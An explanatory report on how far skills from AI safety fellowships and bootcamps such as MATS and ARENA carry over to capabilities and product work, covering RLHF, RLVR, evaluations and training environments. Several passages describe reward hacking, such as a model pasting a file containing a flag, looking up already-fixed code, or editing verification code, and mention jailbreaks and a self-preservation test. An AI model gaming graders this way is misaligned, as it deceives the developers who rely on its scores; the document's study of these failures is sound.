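# How far the skills taught in AI safety fellowships carry over to capabilities and product work

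## What the fellowships teach and what it means for a skill to transfer

AI safety is the field of research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Many newcomers enter the field through short training programmes. An AI safety fellowship is a funded programme of weeks or months in which a participant does a safety research project under a mentor. A bootcamp is a shorter taught course of exercises that people often take before applying for a fellowship.

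Most of what the fellowships teach is practical. Participants fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on chosen data or rewards to change its behaviour. They build evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that measure what a model can do or tends to do. They also learn interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to explain or predict its behaviour. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, need many of the same skills to make models more capable and turn them into products to sell.

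In 2023, the research fellowship MATS addressed the worry that such programmes speed up AI development by training people who go on to make models more capable. It replied that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, that it recruits people who want to reduce catastrophic risk, and that one additional typical participant working on safety is worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers.

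### The main programmes

MATS, short for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, reports 631 participants since late 2021. Its Summer 2026 cohort was to be its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Berkeley and London. During the main phase, which lasts ten to twelve weeks, fellows work full time on a research project, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually see a research manager who helps with strategy and obstacles. They traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for another six to twelve months of funded work, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied.

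Only one of the seven MATS tracks, the empirical one, is for machine-learning experiments. The others cover theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organisations. Any figure for "MATS alumni" therefore includes both people who spent three months fine-tuning models and people who spent that time working on treaties or proofs.

According to figures on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied most of the cash MATS received in 2025, about $15.5 million of roughly $20.9 million. The page lists frontier labs only as donors of computing credits. Google gave an estimated $100,000 worth in November 2025, and OpenAI gave $120,000 worth in March 2026.

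Anthropic runs and funds the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship that it says more than 200 people have gone through since early 2025. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with a mentor. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing and aims to produce a public output such as a paper. In its advert for the security track, Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow can therefore finish the program with little practice on the company's own training systems.

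At LASR Labs, in London, each team of three or four people writes one paper with a supervisor. Pivotal, also in London, gives each fellow an external mentor for nine weeks. OpenAI has a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. The standard bootcamp is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator.

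| Programme | Length | Size | Main funder | What a participant produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 months more | 120 fellows (summer 2026) | Coefficient Giving | A research project, a written plan and a symposium talk |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | 26 finishers (ARENA 8.0) | Coefficient Giving | Coding exercises and a one-week capstone project |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic | A public output, typically a paper |
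| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Teams of 3–4 | Coefficient Giving, through the charity Arcadia Impact | One paper per team |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, with up to 6 months more | About 25 fellows | – | A mentored research project |

The entry for LASR Labs is based on a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*. The October 2024 grant of £1,256,600 also had to cover an office and student groups.

Pay varies widely between fellowships, and this affects who applies. ARENA offers no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. LASR Labs pays £11,000 for its 13 weeks, and MATS pays $1,250 a week. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, about three times the MATS rate, although MATS also provides meals and housing. In 2023 MATS said it deliberately set its grants below industry pay, as one of several barriers meant to make the programme less attractive than comparable ones in the AI industry.

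A fellowship mostly adds judgement to the skills taught in a bootcamp. MATS says it tries to develop depth in one specialism, breadth across the field, and "taste", meaning good judgement about which questions to pursue, how to measure progress and when to drop a line of work. Its description of taste includes weighing the risk that a piece of research will advance capabilities. LASR Labs participants practise the same kind of judgement in their first week, when they read and criticise a handful of candidate projects before saying which they want. At least two skills might therefore carry over to a job elsewhere, using the tools and choosing what to do with them, though the second is much harder to see in a syllabus.

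### ARENA as the standard hands-on course

ARENA 8.0 ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. The programme received 571 applications, and 27 people started and 26 finished. Twelve of those who finished held or were working towards a doctorate.

| Week | Dates in 2026 | Subject | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | May 25–29 | Neural network fundamentals | PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks; how networks learn from their errors |
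| 1 | June 1–5 | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | Building a small language model; methods for reading and altering a model's internal activity |
| 2 | June 8–12 | Reinforcement learning | Training by reward, including rewards based on human preferences and rewards for answers that a program can check |
| 3 | June 15–19 | Evaluations of language models | Working out what could go wrong; writing test questions; building AI agents; AI control, which is about limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
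| 4 | June 22–26 | Capstone projects | A short research project, with careers talks alongside |

On most days before the capstone, participants attend a morning lecture and then work through structured exercises in pairs, programming together. ARENA publishes the exercises free online, and other courses use them. TARA, for example, teaches the ARENA curriculum in Asia-Pacific cities on Saturdays over 14 weeks, to people who work or study full-time.

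The written curriculum is too large for anyone to finish in five weeks. Kaieda, a Japanese engineer studying it alone, counted its exercise sets in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (August 2026). Chapter 0 (fundamentals) has six sets, chapter 1 (transformers and interpretability) has twelve, and chapters 2 (reinforcement learning), 3 (evaluations) and 4 (alignment science) have five each.

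Chapter 4, the newest, was released around the start of March 2026 by Callum McDougall, the founder of ARENA. Three of its five sets draw directly on material from Anthropic's alignment science blog. The five sets cover models that pick up bad behaviour from narrow training, experiments on whether apparent misbehaviour is what it seems, the reasoning of models that think in steps, model personas, and AI agents that probe other models for faults. Someone training for an ordinary machine-learning job would be less likely to meet this material than anything else in the course, while Chapters 0 and 2 could be used in a general machine-learning course with few changes. Chapter 4 has no week of its own in the timetable. In its call for applicants to ARENA 9.0, scheduled for October 5 to November 6, 2026, ARENA planned to cover some alignment science during the interpretability week.

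McDougall also changed the advice on using AI coding assistants. In earlier versions of the course, participants were told to fill in the exercises without one, so that they would understand each calculation. McDougall now leans towards letting them use language models to move faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. Participants seem to want to go further, since workflows for coding with AI agents were among the additions they most often requested after ARENA 8.0. If that continues, graduates will take away less skill in writing a training loop and more in noticing when one has gone wrong.

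Most of the evidence on how much people learn comes from their own ratings. At ARENA, the average self-rating on a ten-point scale rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. These scores measure the confidence of people who had just enjoyed a course, and no employer has compared them with job performance. Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. If that guess is roughly right, a determined person could learn the technical content from the free materials in a little over two months without passing ARENA's selection, which is also relevant to the worry about capabilities.

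### Safety, capabilities and product roles

A safety role is a job whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems. A capabilities role is a job making models more capable, such as work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, mostly on text) or reinforcement learning. A product role is a job turning models into things customers use.

These definitions are based on purpose because the jobs often can't be told apart by their daily tasks. Two engineers can write nearly the same training code, one to stop a model from deceiving its users and the other to raise a model's score on programming problems.

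Purpose does not always separate safety work from capabilities and product work either. LASR Labs names OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team among the places where its alumni have gone. Someone on such a team might test whether a model could help a novice break into a computer network. The stated purpose is to find a danger before it does damage, so this is a safety role. But the test is only informative if the tester uses good prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, and a capabilities team would like to know how to do that too. The results can also help a company decide that a model is fit to release, which serves the product. A person who thinks the tests prevent disasters and a person who thinks they mostly smooth the way to launch will classify the same job differently, and a reader can't tell from a table of alumni destinations which of them is right.

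### Three questions that people run together

Saying that a skill transfers can mean that it is usable in other work, that employers would hire someone for having it, or that alumni do use it in other work. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Whether a skill is usable elsewhere is a technical question. Comparing the fellowship exercises with the tasks of a capabilities or product job shows how much would have to change: the data, the reward, the scale, or the whole method. ARENA acknowledges that its skills carry over, saying it looks for participants likely to pursue safety over general AI development "despite teaching skills applicable to both". How far they carry over is an open question. For example, someone who has implemented a reinforcement learning algorithm on a small problem understands the idea, but has not kept a training run going across thousands of chips.

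Employers may not pay for a usable skill, perhaps because plenty of applicants already have it, AI tools now do it cheaply, or the job requires something harder. The evidence on which skills they pay for comes from job adverts, interview tasks and the testimony of people who hire. Anthropic's own fellowship, which has expanded beyond safety, provides some direct evidence. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort that starts in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. In an advert for the expanded programme, Anthropic says that it expects "significant overlap in the types of skills and responsibilities across the roles" and considers candidates for every workstream by default. This is good evidence that the tracks share a common core of skills at the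 point of entry, but weaker evidence about experienced hires. Even for fellows, some workstreams may add their own assessment steps.

Only career records can show what alumni go on to do, but they are easy to misread. MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI among the employers of its alumni, but all four hire for safety, capabilities and product work, so the employer's name doesn't show which kind of work an alumnus does. Career records also don't establish whether a fellowship led to a job. All six people who left ARENA 8.0 with a confirmed full-time safety job had the offer before the course began. Likewise, when an alumnus with a doctorate in machine learning joins a pretraining team, the doctorate may explain the hire better than the five-week ARENA course does. A proper test would compare participants with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

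The answers can differ. Frontier labs might want to hire bootcamp graduates for reinforcement learning, but few graduates might want to go because the programmes chose them for their interest in safety. Selection would then limit the risk. Or an alumnus might take a product job and never use anything the fellowship taught. The programme would then have lost a safety researcher, but its teaching would not have contributed to capabilities.

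### Skills that move with a person and findings that do not need one

Safety training programmes produce research as well as researchers, and that research can also be used in capabilities and product work. Arguments about careers often unintentionally fail to separate this from the skills that researchers take with them.

Quentin Feuillade-Montixi's career is an example of someone taking skills from one organisation to another. According to MATS, Feuillade-Montixi worked after the fellowship as a contractor for the evaluation organisation METR, testing GPT-4 before its release. Feuillade-Montixi then co-founded a company, PRISM Eval, and created an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. At the start-up, Feuillade-Montixi could draw on the experience of testing models for METR.

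Findings carry over differently from skills, because a company can use a published finding without hiring the fellow behind it or anyone else from the programme. A fellow at Anthropic developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its makers have trained it to refuse. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards under which it deployed models that needed its "ASL3" level of protection. Once a method like this is public, another company can build the same defence from the paper.

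Different decisions affect the two routes. If a programme changed its curriculum or admissions, its alumni would carry different skills into their next jobs, but the papers already in circulation would remain as useful to a capabilities team as before. Withholding a paper limits the spread of its findings, but the person who wrote it still knows how to do the work. Researchers can trace a finding through citations, code and companies' technical documents, but a survey of where alumni work would not show its spread.

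## Training and fine-tuning models

The training exercises are the part of ARENA closest to the daily work of a capabilities team. Participants write small versions of the post-training steps that companies use, after pretraining, to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant or a coding tool.

### Building a model and training it on examples

Participants start by building a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Participants write a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, attention layers that let each position in the text draw on earlier ones, ordinary neural layers in between, and a final step that turns the numbers into probabilities. Together, these parts make up GPT-2, which OpenAI released in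 2019. In ARENA's survey at its eighth course, average self-rated confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of ten. The starting score means that many participants roughly knew how to build one before they came.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already predicts text and trains it on examples of good answers. For each example, the code compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, computes an error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which ARENA lists among its topics for autumn 2026, reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training by Nathan Lambert, supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to format its answers and follow instructions.

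### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In reinforcement learning, the model has no correct answer to copy. It tries something and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main algorithm in the course is PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, where "policy" means the network that chooses the actions. Participants first use it on CartPole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every time step. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, an unofficial guide to ARENA's notebooks, sets out roughly these steps:

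1. Run the current policy and record each situation, the action taken, its probability and the reward.
2. Estimate with a second network, the critic, how much reward to expect from each situation.
3. Subtract that estimate from the reward that followed. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive if things went better than expected.
4. Make actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely, within a limit.

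To set the limit, PPO compares the updated policy with the one that collected the data. Let ρ be the probability that the updated policy gives an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action that went better than expected earns no further credit once its probability has grown by 20%. This makes it harder for one lucky batch of experience to wreck the policy. Two more terms train the critic and discourage the policy from settling on one action too early.

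Participants then move from the cart to GPT-2. The situation is now the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the model is scored only when its answer is complete. At ARENA 8.0, participants' self-rated confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. They guessed that learning the week's reinforcement learning material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks, longer than for any other week of the course.

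### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In the full version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model, using this objective:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

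Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, R is the reward, and E is an average over many prompts and answers. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the copy's. If the copy gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.22. If the two models' probabilities are identical, it is zero. The engineer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

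The same objective appears in Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines*, written for students on an ordinary university course. Stanford's reason for the penalty is that the policy would otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

One ARENA exercise shows this with a deliberately silly reward, the number of full stops in the answer. arena-in-12-weeks describes how, without the penalty, the model drifts into abbreviations, decimals and sentence fragments. Suppose that ordinary prose averages 5 full stops at a divergence of 1, and a string of abbreviations averages 12 at a divergence of 40. With β = 0.1, the totals are 4.9 and 8, so training favours the abbreviations. With β = 0.5, they are 4.5 and −8, so it favours the prose. Safety researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking and study it because a more capable model could exploit a bad reward in harmful ways. Product teams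 also have to prevent it, since customers won't pay for unusable answers.

The exercise covers only the last part of RLHF. A fixed scoring function replaces the reward model, so participants do not collect human rankings or train a network on them. They can also build on a PPO implementation that already works.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running the code the model wrote. ARENA's January 2026 course covered RLHF but not RLVR. ARENA then announced new RLVR material for the next course as part of a larger update to keep up with the field. David Quarel, ARENA's head teaching assistant, wrote the material.

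Learning RLVR is a small step for someone who already knows RLHF. In *Lecture 3* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert presents RLVR as the same algorithms with a different source of reward. The autumn 2026 topic list also includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the critic by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average.

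ARENA now teaches RLVR to everyone who takes the course, which raises more concern about capabilities than teaching RLHF does. According to the RLHF Book, RLHF mostly affects style and subtle preferences, with a smaller gain in ability. Companies use RLVR to make models better at tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. Safety researchers have good reasons to learn RLVR, since they need to be able to run such training to study how it goes wrong, but it is also a core method of capabilities teams.

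### Swapping the reward

A sketch of the training code shows how little of it depends on the purpose:

```
def train(model, start, prompts, reward, beta):
    for batch in prompts:
        answers = model.generate(batch)
        scores  = reward(batch, answers)
        drift   = kl(model, start, batch, answers)
        update(model, ppo(scores, answers) - beta * drift)

train(model, start, prompts, harmlessness,      beta)
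train(model, start, prompts, customer_rating,   beta)
train(model, start, prompts, unit_tests_passed, beta)
```

All three calls use the same function, `train`, but the scores come from different sources. In the first call, a reward model scores how harmless each answer is. In the second, it predicts how a customer would rate the answer. In the third, a program runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code works as intended. In each case, `train` receives a list of numbers and no information about what they stand for.

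An engineer would still change a few things around the training loop. A coding model needs programming problems as prompts, and the best β may differ. Most of the new work would go into the reward, because running a model's code safely takes an isolated environment, and customer ratings are noisy and slow to collect. Someone who has only done the harmlessness version would have to learn all this, but could keep the loop.

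Companies also combine these purposes in a single training run. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* documents the main reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3 Super, one of the company's language models. The stage uses 21 training environments at once, each a set of tasks with a scoring rule that supplies the reward. The environments cover safety as well as maths, code, chat and puzzles, so an engineer who maintains the run is doing safety, capabilities and product work at the same time.

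### A flawed model and a product, step by step

Safety researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to have a known flaw so they can study how the flaw arises and test whether their tools can find it. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for study. A fellow might fine-tune a model to flatter its users, while an engineer at a software company might fine-tune one to answer support questions.

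| Step | The flattering model | The support model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few thousand conversations in which the assistant praises bad plans | A few thousand conversations in which the assistant solves the customer's problem |
| Training loop | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | Compare copies to see when the flattery begins | Compare copies to pick the best one, and keep an older one to fall back on |
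| Testing | Confirm that the model flatters and is otherwise normal, then see whether detection tools notice | Measure accuracy, tone, speed and cost, then try the model on some real customers |

The fellow could do the engineer's first three steps with hardly any new training. Even the saved file can have the same form. A talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes companies deploying product models either as full weights or as a LoRA add-on.

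The criteria for success are quite different, though. The fellow needs the flaw to be real and well understood, and it doesn't matter if the model is useless for anything else. The project can end with a paper, and Anthropic reports that over 80% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts produced one. The support model has to keep working after release, on questions that nobody thought of during testing. Its failures are also used in the next round of training, and AI Engineer's summary treats turning real customer interactions into a useful training signal as an unsolved problem. A fellow who has only worked with a fixed dataset will have had little practice at this.

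### Training at scale

A participant can fine-tune GPT-2 on one GPU. Frontier labs spread a single run over thousands, which means splitting the model and the data between GPUs, keeping them synchronized, and recovering when some of them fail. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, the instructions for the wider reinforcement learning process, includes a single-GPU run, but only as a quick test that the set-up works. A bootcamp exercise is closer to this test than to the real stages, which run on a cluster.

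Large training runs also raise problems that don't show up in small ones. ARENA's exercises train on one reward at a time. When NVIDIA did that with a large model, performance on other benchmarks fell severely, so its engineers train on all 21 environments together. Brown, the speaker in AI Engineer's summary, prefers to train a separate expert model for each ability and then distil them, which means training a single model to imitate the experts. A textbook exercise can't settle which method suits a given model, and engineers who have tried both on large runs have knowledge that bootcamp graduates lack.

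ARENA's second course, in 2023, had a four-day chapter called Training at Scale, which covered GPUs, parallelism and distributed training. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) announced that this material would no longer have its own chapter and that the most important parts would move into others. ARENA's autumn 2026 topic list has no entry for distributed training.

McDougall and O'Rourke say ARENA dropped the chapter because of participant feedback and limited testing, not to avoid helping capabilities teams. Participants gave it a median score of 5 out of 10 for how well its material was structured, compared with 9 for the transformers chapter. People who had hoped to learn about scale wanted to build more from scratch and rely less on ready-made libraries. McDougall and O'Rourke also thought they had tested the material on too few users. Elsewhere in the same document, they cite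 concern about capabilities as one reason they had not yet written core material on adversarial attacks, evaluations and scalable oversight (ways of supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check). ARENA now has a week devoted to evaluations.

Dropping the chapter left a gap that graduates would find hard to fill alone. Most 2023 participants said they could not have learned the material on scale any other way. A fellowship does little to fill the gap. The computing budget that Anthropic gives each fellow pays for many fine-tuning runs on open models but is far too small for a frontier training run.

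Large companies can also teach model training to engineers who already know how to run big systems. PyTorch hosts an introduction to post-training originally written for infrastructure engineers at Meta, who didn't know how to train language models. If a company can teach its engineers the basics with a tutorial, a bootcamp graduate who knows the same basics is useful to it but replaceable. The graduate's skills should carry over most easily to a small company that fine-tunes open models for its own product, and least easily to a pretraining team, where most of the difficulty comes from scale.

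### The dispute over two Anthropic Fellows papers

In August 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, encouraged people to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program and praised its research. Joseph Miller replied that two papers from the last round were not primarily about AI safety, and advised applicants to check that they would not end up on a similar project.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces a way to create a training signal for tasks where nobody has supplied the right answers. The method looks for a set of answers that predict one another well, so that the model's own consistency replaces human labels. Miller thought this was about as helpful to capabilities as research could be, and pointed out that the abstract presents the method as a way to improve the training of frontier models.

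The safety case relied partly on one test of truthfulness and another of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Miller objected to both. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people commonly get wrong, so a model can do well by knowing more without being more honest. The other dataset, Alpaca, consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it is a weak test of harmlessness. Defenders could also call the method scalable oversight. Miller answered that a model with bad goals can be perfectly consistent, and that if every method by which AI helps train better AI counts as safety work, so does recursive self-improvement.

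The other paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, showed that models that reason in steps sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer. One part dealt with safety and reported this kind of decline on a test of self-preservation. Miller complained that most of the paper had nothing to do with safety.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was not a concern if about one project in six ended up outside safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities. Kwa did not directly contest the classification, but argued that research depends on a few big successes and often ends up somewhere other than planned. Kwa added that the inverse-scaling work continued a long-running project with strong links to safety, and that fellows who had spent months on it should be able to publish their findings. Kwa also put investment in capabilities at about 30 times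 investment in safety, so a little extra help would make little difference. Kwa would have felt differently during a ten-year pause on capabilities research.

Miller is more convincing about what kind of work the elicitation paper is. Kwa called it dual-use, and separately listed TruthfulQA among the safety benchmarks that mostly track general ability. As in the reward-swap example, the method is a new way to produce scores or labels, which the training loop will use for any purpose. Kwa's stronger point is that a fellowship allowing only projects with no use to capabilities would have to turn away a good deal of real safety research. The figure of 30 to one doesn't settle how much any particular paper matters, though, because a cheap way to replace human labels could be worth far more to a company than it cost to develop.

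The discussion then turned to motives. Miller used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capabilities research as safety research, and later added that this need not be deliberate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that commercial incentives can bias researchers' judgement without their noticing, and that people should treat safety research from a leading AI company with some suspicion. Another participant, who knew several of the authors, was confident that they sincerely cared about safety and guessed that both papers did more good than harm.

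Miller's practical worry was that someone who joins a safety programme and gets a capabilities project has to either refuse it or spend months on work they came to avoid. Anthropic's fellows have some protection because they can choose their project, but a project can still start as safety research and turn into something else, which Kwa said often happens.

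## Building evaluations

A company can use a safety researcher's evaluation even more directly than it could use the elicitation paper, because it can train a model on the tasks the researcher wrote to test models. For the evaluations week of its January 2026 course, ARENA planned to have participants build a multiple-choice test, run it on current models, and then build AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line.

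### The parts of an evaluation

For the practical work, ARENA uses *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with Meridian Labs. Inspect works with models from more than 20 providers and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. One example in its documentation is a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard form of hacking practice in which the player has to find a short string of text, the flag, hidden in a computer system.

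The builder of an evaluation starts with a claim specific enough to test, such as "Without human help, the model can solve beginner-level hacking exercises in 30 messages or fewer," rather than "The model is good at hacking." A score alone can't show whether a model that can do this is dangerous.

The next step is to assemble the task set. In Inspect, each task pairs an input with a target. Here the input is a prompt plus the files to copy into the system, and the target is the flag. The tasks have to test the ability that the evaluation makes claims about, since a hundred puzzles about weak passwords would provide little evidence of a model's ability to attack a network.

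The harness is the software that lets the model act. For a quiz, it only sends each question and collects the answer. For the hacking exercise, it runs a loop in which the model reasons and chooses a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. In the Inspect example, the model can use a command line and Python, has three attempts to submit the flag, and must finish within 30 messages. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't damage the tester's computer. A model with worse tools or fewer messages would probably score lower, so a low score may reflect a poor harness.

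A scoring rule then turns each attempt into a number. In the hacking exercise, the model passes if the flag appears in its submitted answer. Algebra answers are harder to mark because 2x+3 and 3+2x are the same answer but different text, so Inspect's documentation uses a model to judge whether two expressions match. One of Inspect's standard graders uses the model under test as its judge by default, but a careful evaluator would usually choose another model.

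The last part is the analysis. Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of task in the claim, the standard error is

√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 100 ) ≈ 0.0485

or about 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 9.5 points either side, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Halving that margin would take 400 tasks.

Now suppose a second model solves 70. Its eight-point lead could easily be luck, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 13 points if the two results are independent. Comparing the models task by task would usually give a more precise answer, because both attempted the same tasks. None of these calculations would reveal a badly chosen task set or a scoring rule with a loophole. The score also needs a baseline, such as how human beginners or last year's models did on the same tasks.

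Some participants in ARENA's eighth course wanted more help telling strong evaluations from weak ones, including with baselines and statistical significance. Their average confidence in designing evaluations still rose from 5.0 to 8.1 out of ten, and in building an agent from 4.5 to 8.3. They estimated that they could have learned the week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, the shortest estimate for any part of the course. The mechanics of running an evaluation are apparently quick to learn, and graduates may be overconfident about the analysis.

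### Turning a test into a training environment

A training environment has the same parts. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect regards an environment as structurally identical to an evaluation, with a task, a harness and a grader. The difference is in what happens to the score. To train a model on the hacking exercises, an engineer would go through roughly these steps:

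1. Set aside some of the tasks, so that there is still something to test the model on later.
2. Have the model attempt each remaining task many times, say 64.
3. Run the same scoring rule on every attempt, giving 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Compare each score with the average for that task, as in GRPO. If 8 of the 64 succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success is 0.875 above it and each failure 0.125 below.
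5. Update the model in favour of the successful attempts, and repeat.
6. Test the trained model on the tasks from step 1.

The evaluator's tasks, harness and scoring rule could all go into this process unchanged, but they might not work well there, partly because the tasks may be too easy or too hard. If all 64 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that scores 62 out of 100 might always solve 62 of the tasks and never solve the other 38, in which case the tasks would be useless for training it, even though the score is a good test result.

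Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, drew on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build training environments. Several wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Flaws in the scoring rule also matter far more in training. In the hacking exercise, a model could pass by pasting in the whole contents of a file that happened to contain the flag. A person reading the test transcripts might notice and discount the result, but in training the model would be rewarded for it and do it more. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In one case they described, a model asked to fix a bug looks up later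 versions of the code, where a human has already fixed it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check an environment for such tricks.

*How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap*, a guide from A.Team, a company that supplies engineers, advises keeping the grader where the agent can't edit it, testing on cases the agent never sees, and checking whether the agent has changed the verification code. A safety researcher who studies reward hacking already has the suspicion this work requires. A.Team also notes that the same people often build both evaluations and training environments, and insists on keeping the evaluations separate from the environments. Once a model has trained on a task, a high score may only mean it has learned that task.

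Companies can also collect the successful attempts from the same material and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain found that this suits tasks where a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

### Turning a test into a release test

A phone company might want an AI assistant to handle billing complaints. To test one, an engineer could replace the hacking exercises with 100 past complaints, and the command line with a copy of the billing system. The scoring rule would check whether the right refund reached the right account. Inspect would run this test in much the same way as the hacking test, but its limits on time and cost would matter more, since customers may not wait an hour for a refund.

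| | Safety evaluation | Training environment | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hacking exercises | The same exercises, with some held back | A customer's past requests |
| Harness | Command line in a sandbox | The same, run many times per task | Copy of the customer's software |
| Scoring rule | Did the model find the flag? | The same, with loopholes closed | Did the model reach the right outcome, at what cost and speed? |
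| Use of the score | Judge whether the model is dangerous | Update the model | Decide whether to release it |

The statistics also carry over. If the current assistant resolves 62 complaints and a new version resolves 70, the engineer has to consider whether the difference could be due to chance, just as a safety researcher does when comparing two models.

The new part is deciding what counts as a good outcome for a particular customer and keeping the tasks up to date as customers' problems change. AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Brown describes how a company can use the same tasks, harness and rewards for both training and agents already at work. The tasks can come from a fixed dataset or a live stream of product requests. A company set up this way has little reason to employ separate groups of engineers for product measurement and training data.

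### The market for training environments

Most of the evidence that companies pay for this work is recent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies selling training environments by January 2026. Some of these companies build copies of shopping and delivery websites for agents to practise on, often for about $20,000 each. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop its ChatGPT Agent, and 200 would have cost $4 million at that price.

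Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single task usually cost $200 to $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as those that let the seller supply other labs.

The best-known figure for the market comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning (RL) environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both could be right, because the first figure describes a discussion and the second covers only part of the market, but the second is better evidence of what Anthropic had actually bought.

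Companies that supply AI labs use the same skills to measure models and to train them. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor describes having software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers build evaluations and environments together, to measure models and then improve them. Jennifer Li of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said in Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies* that the big labs were all building environments themselves and also looking for outside suppliers of environments and evaluations. But an employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training work were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

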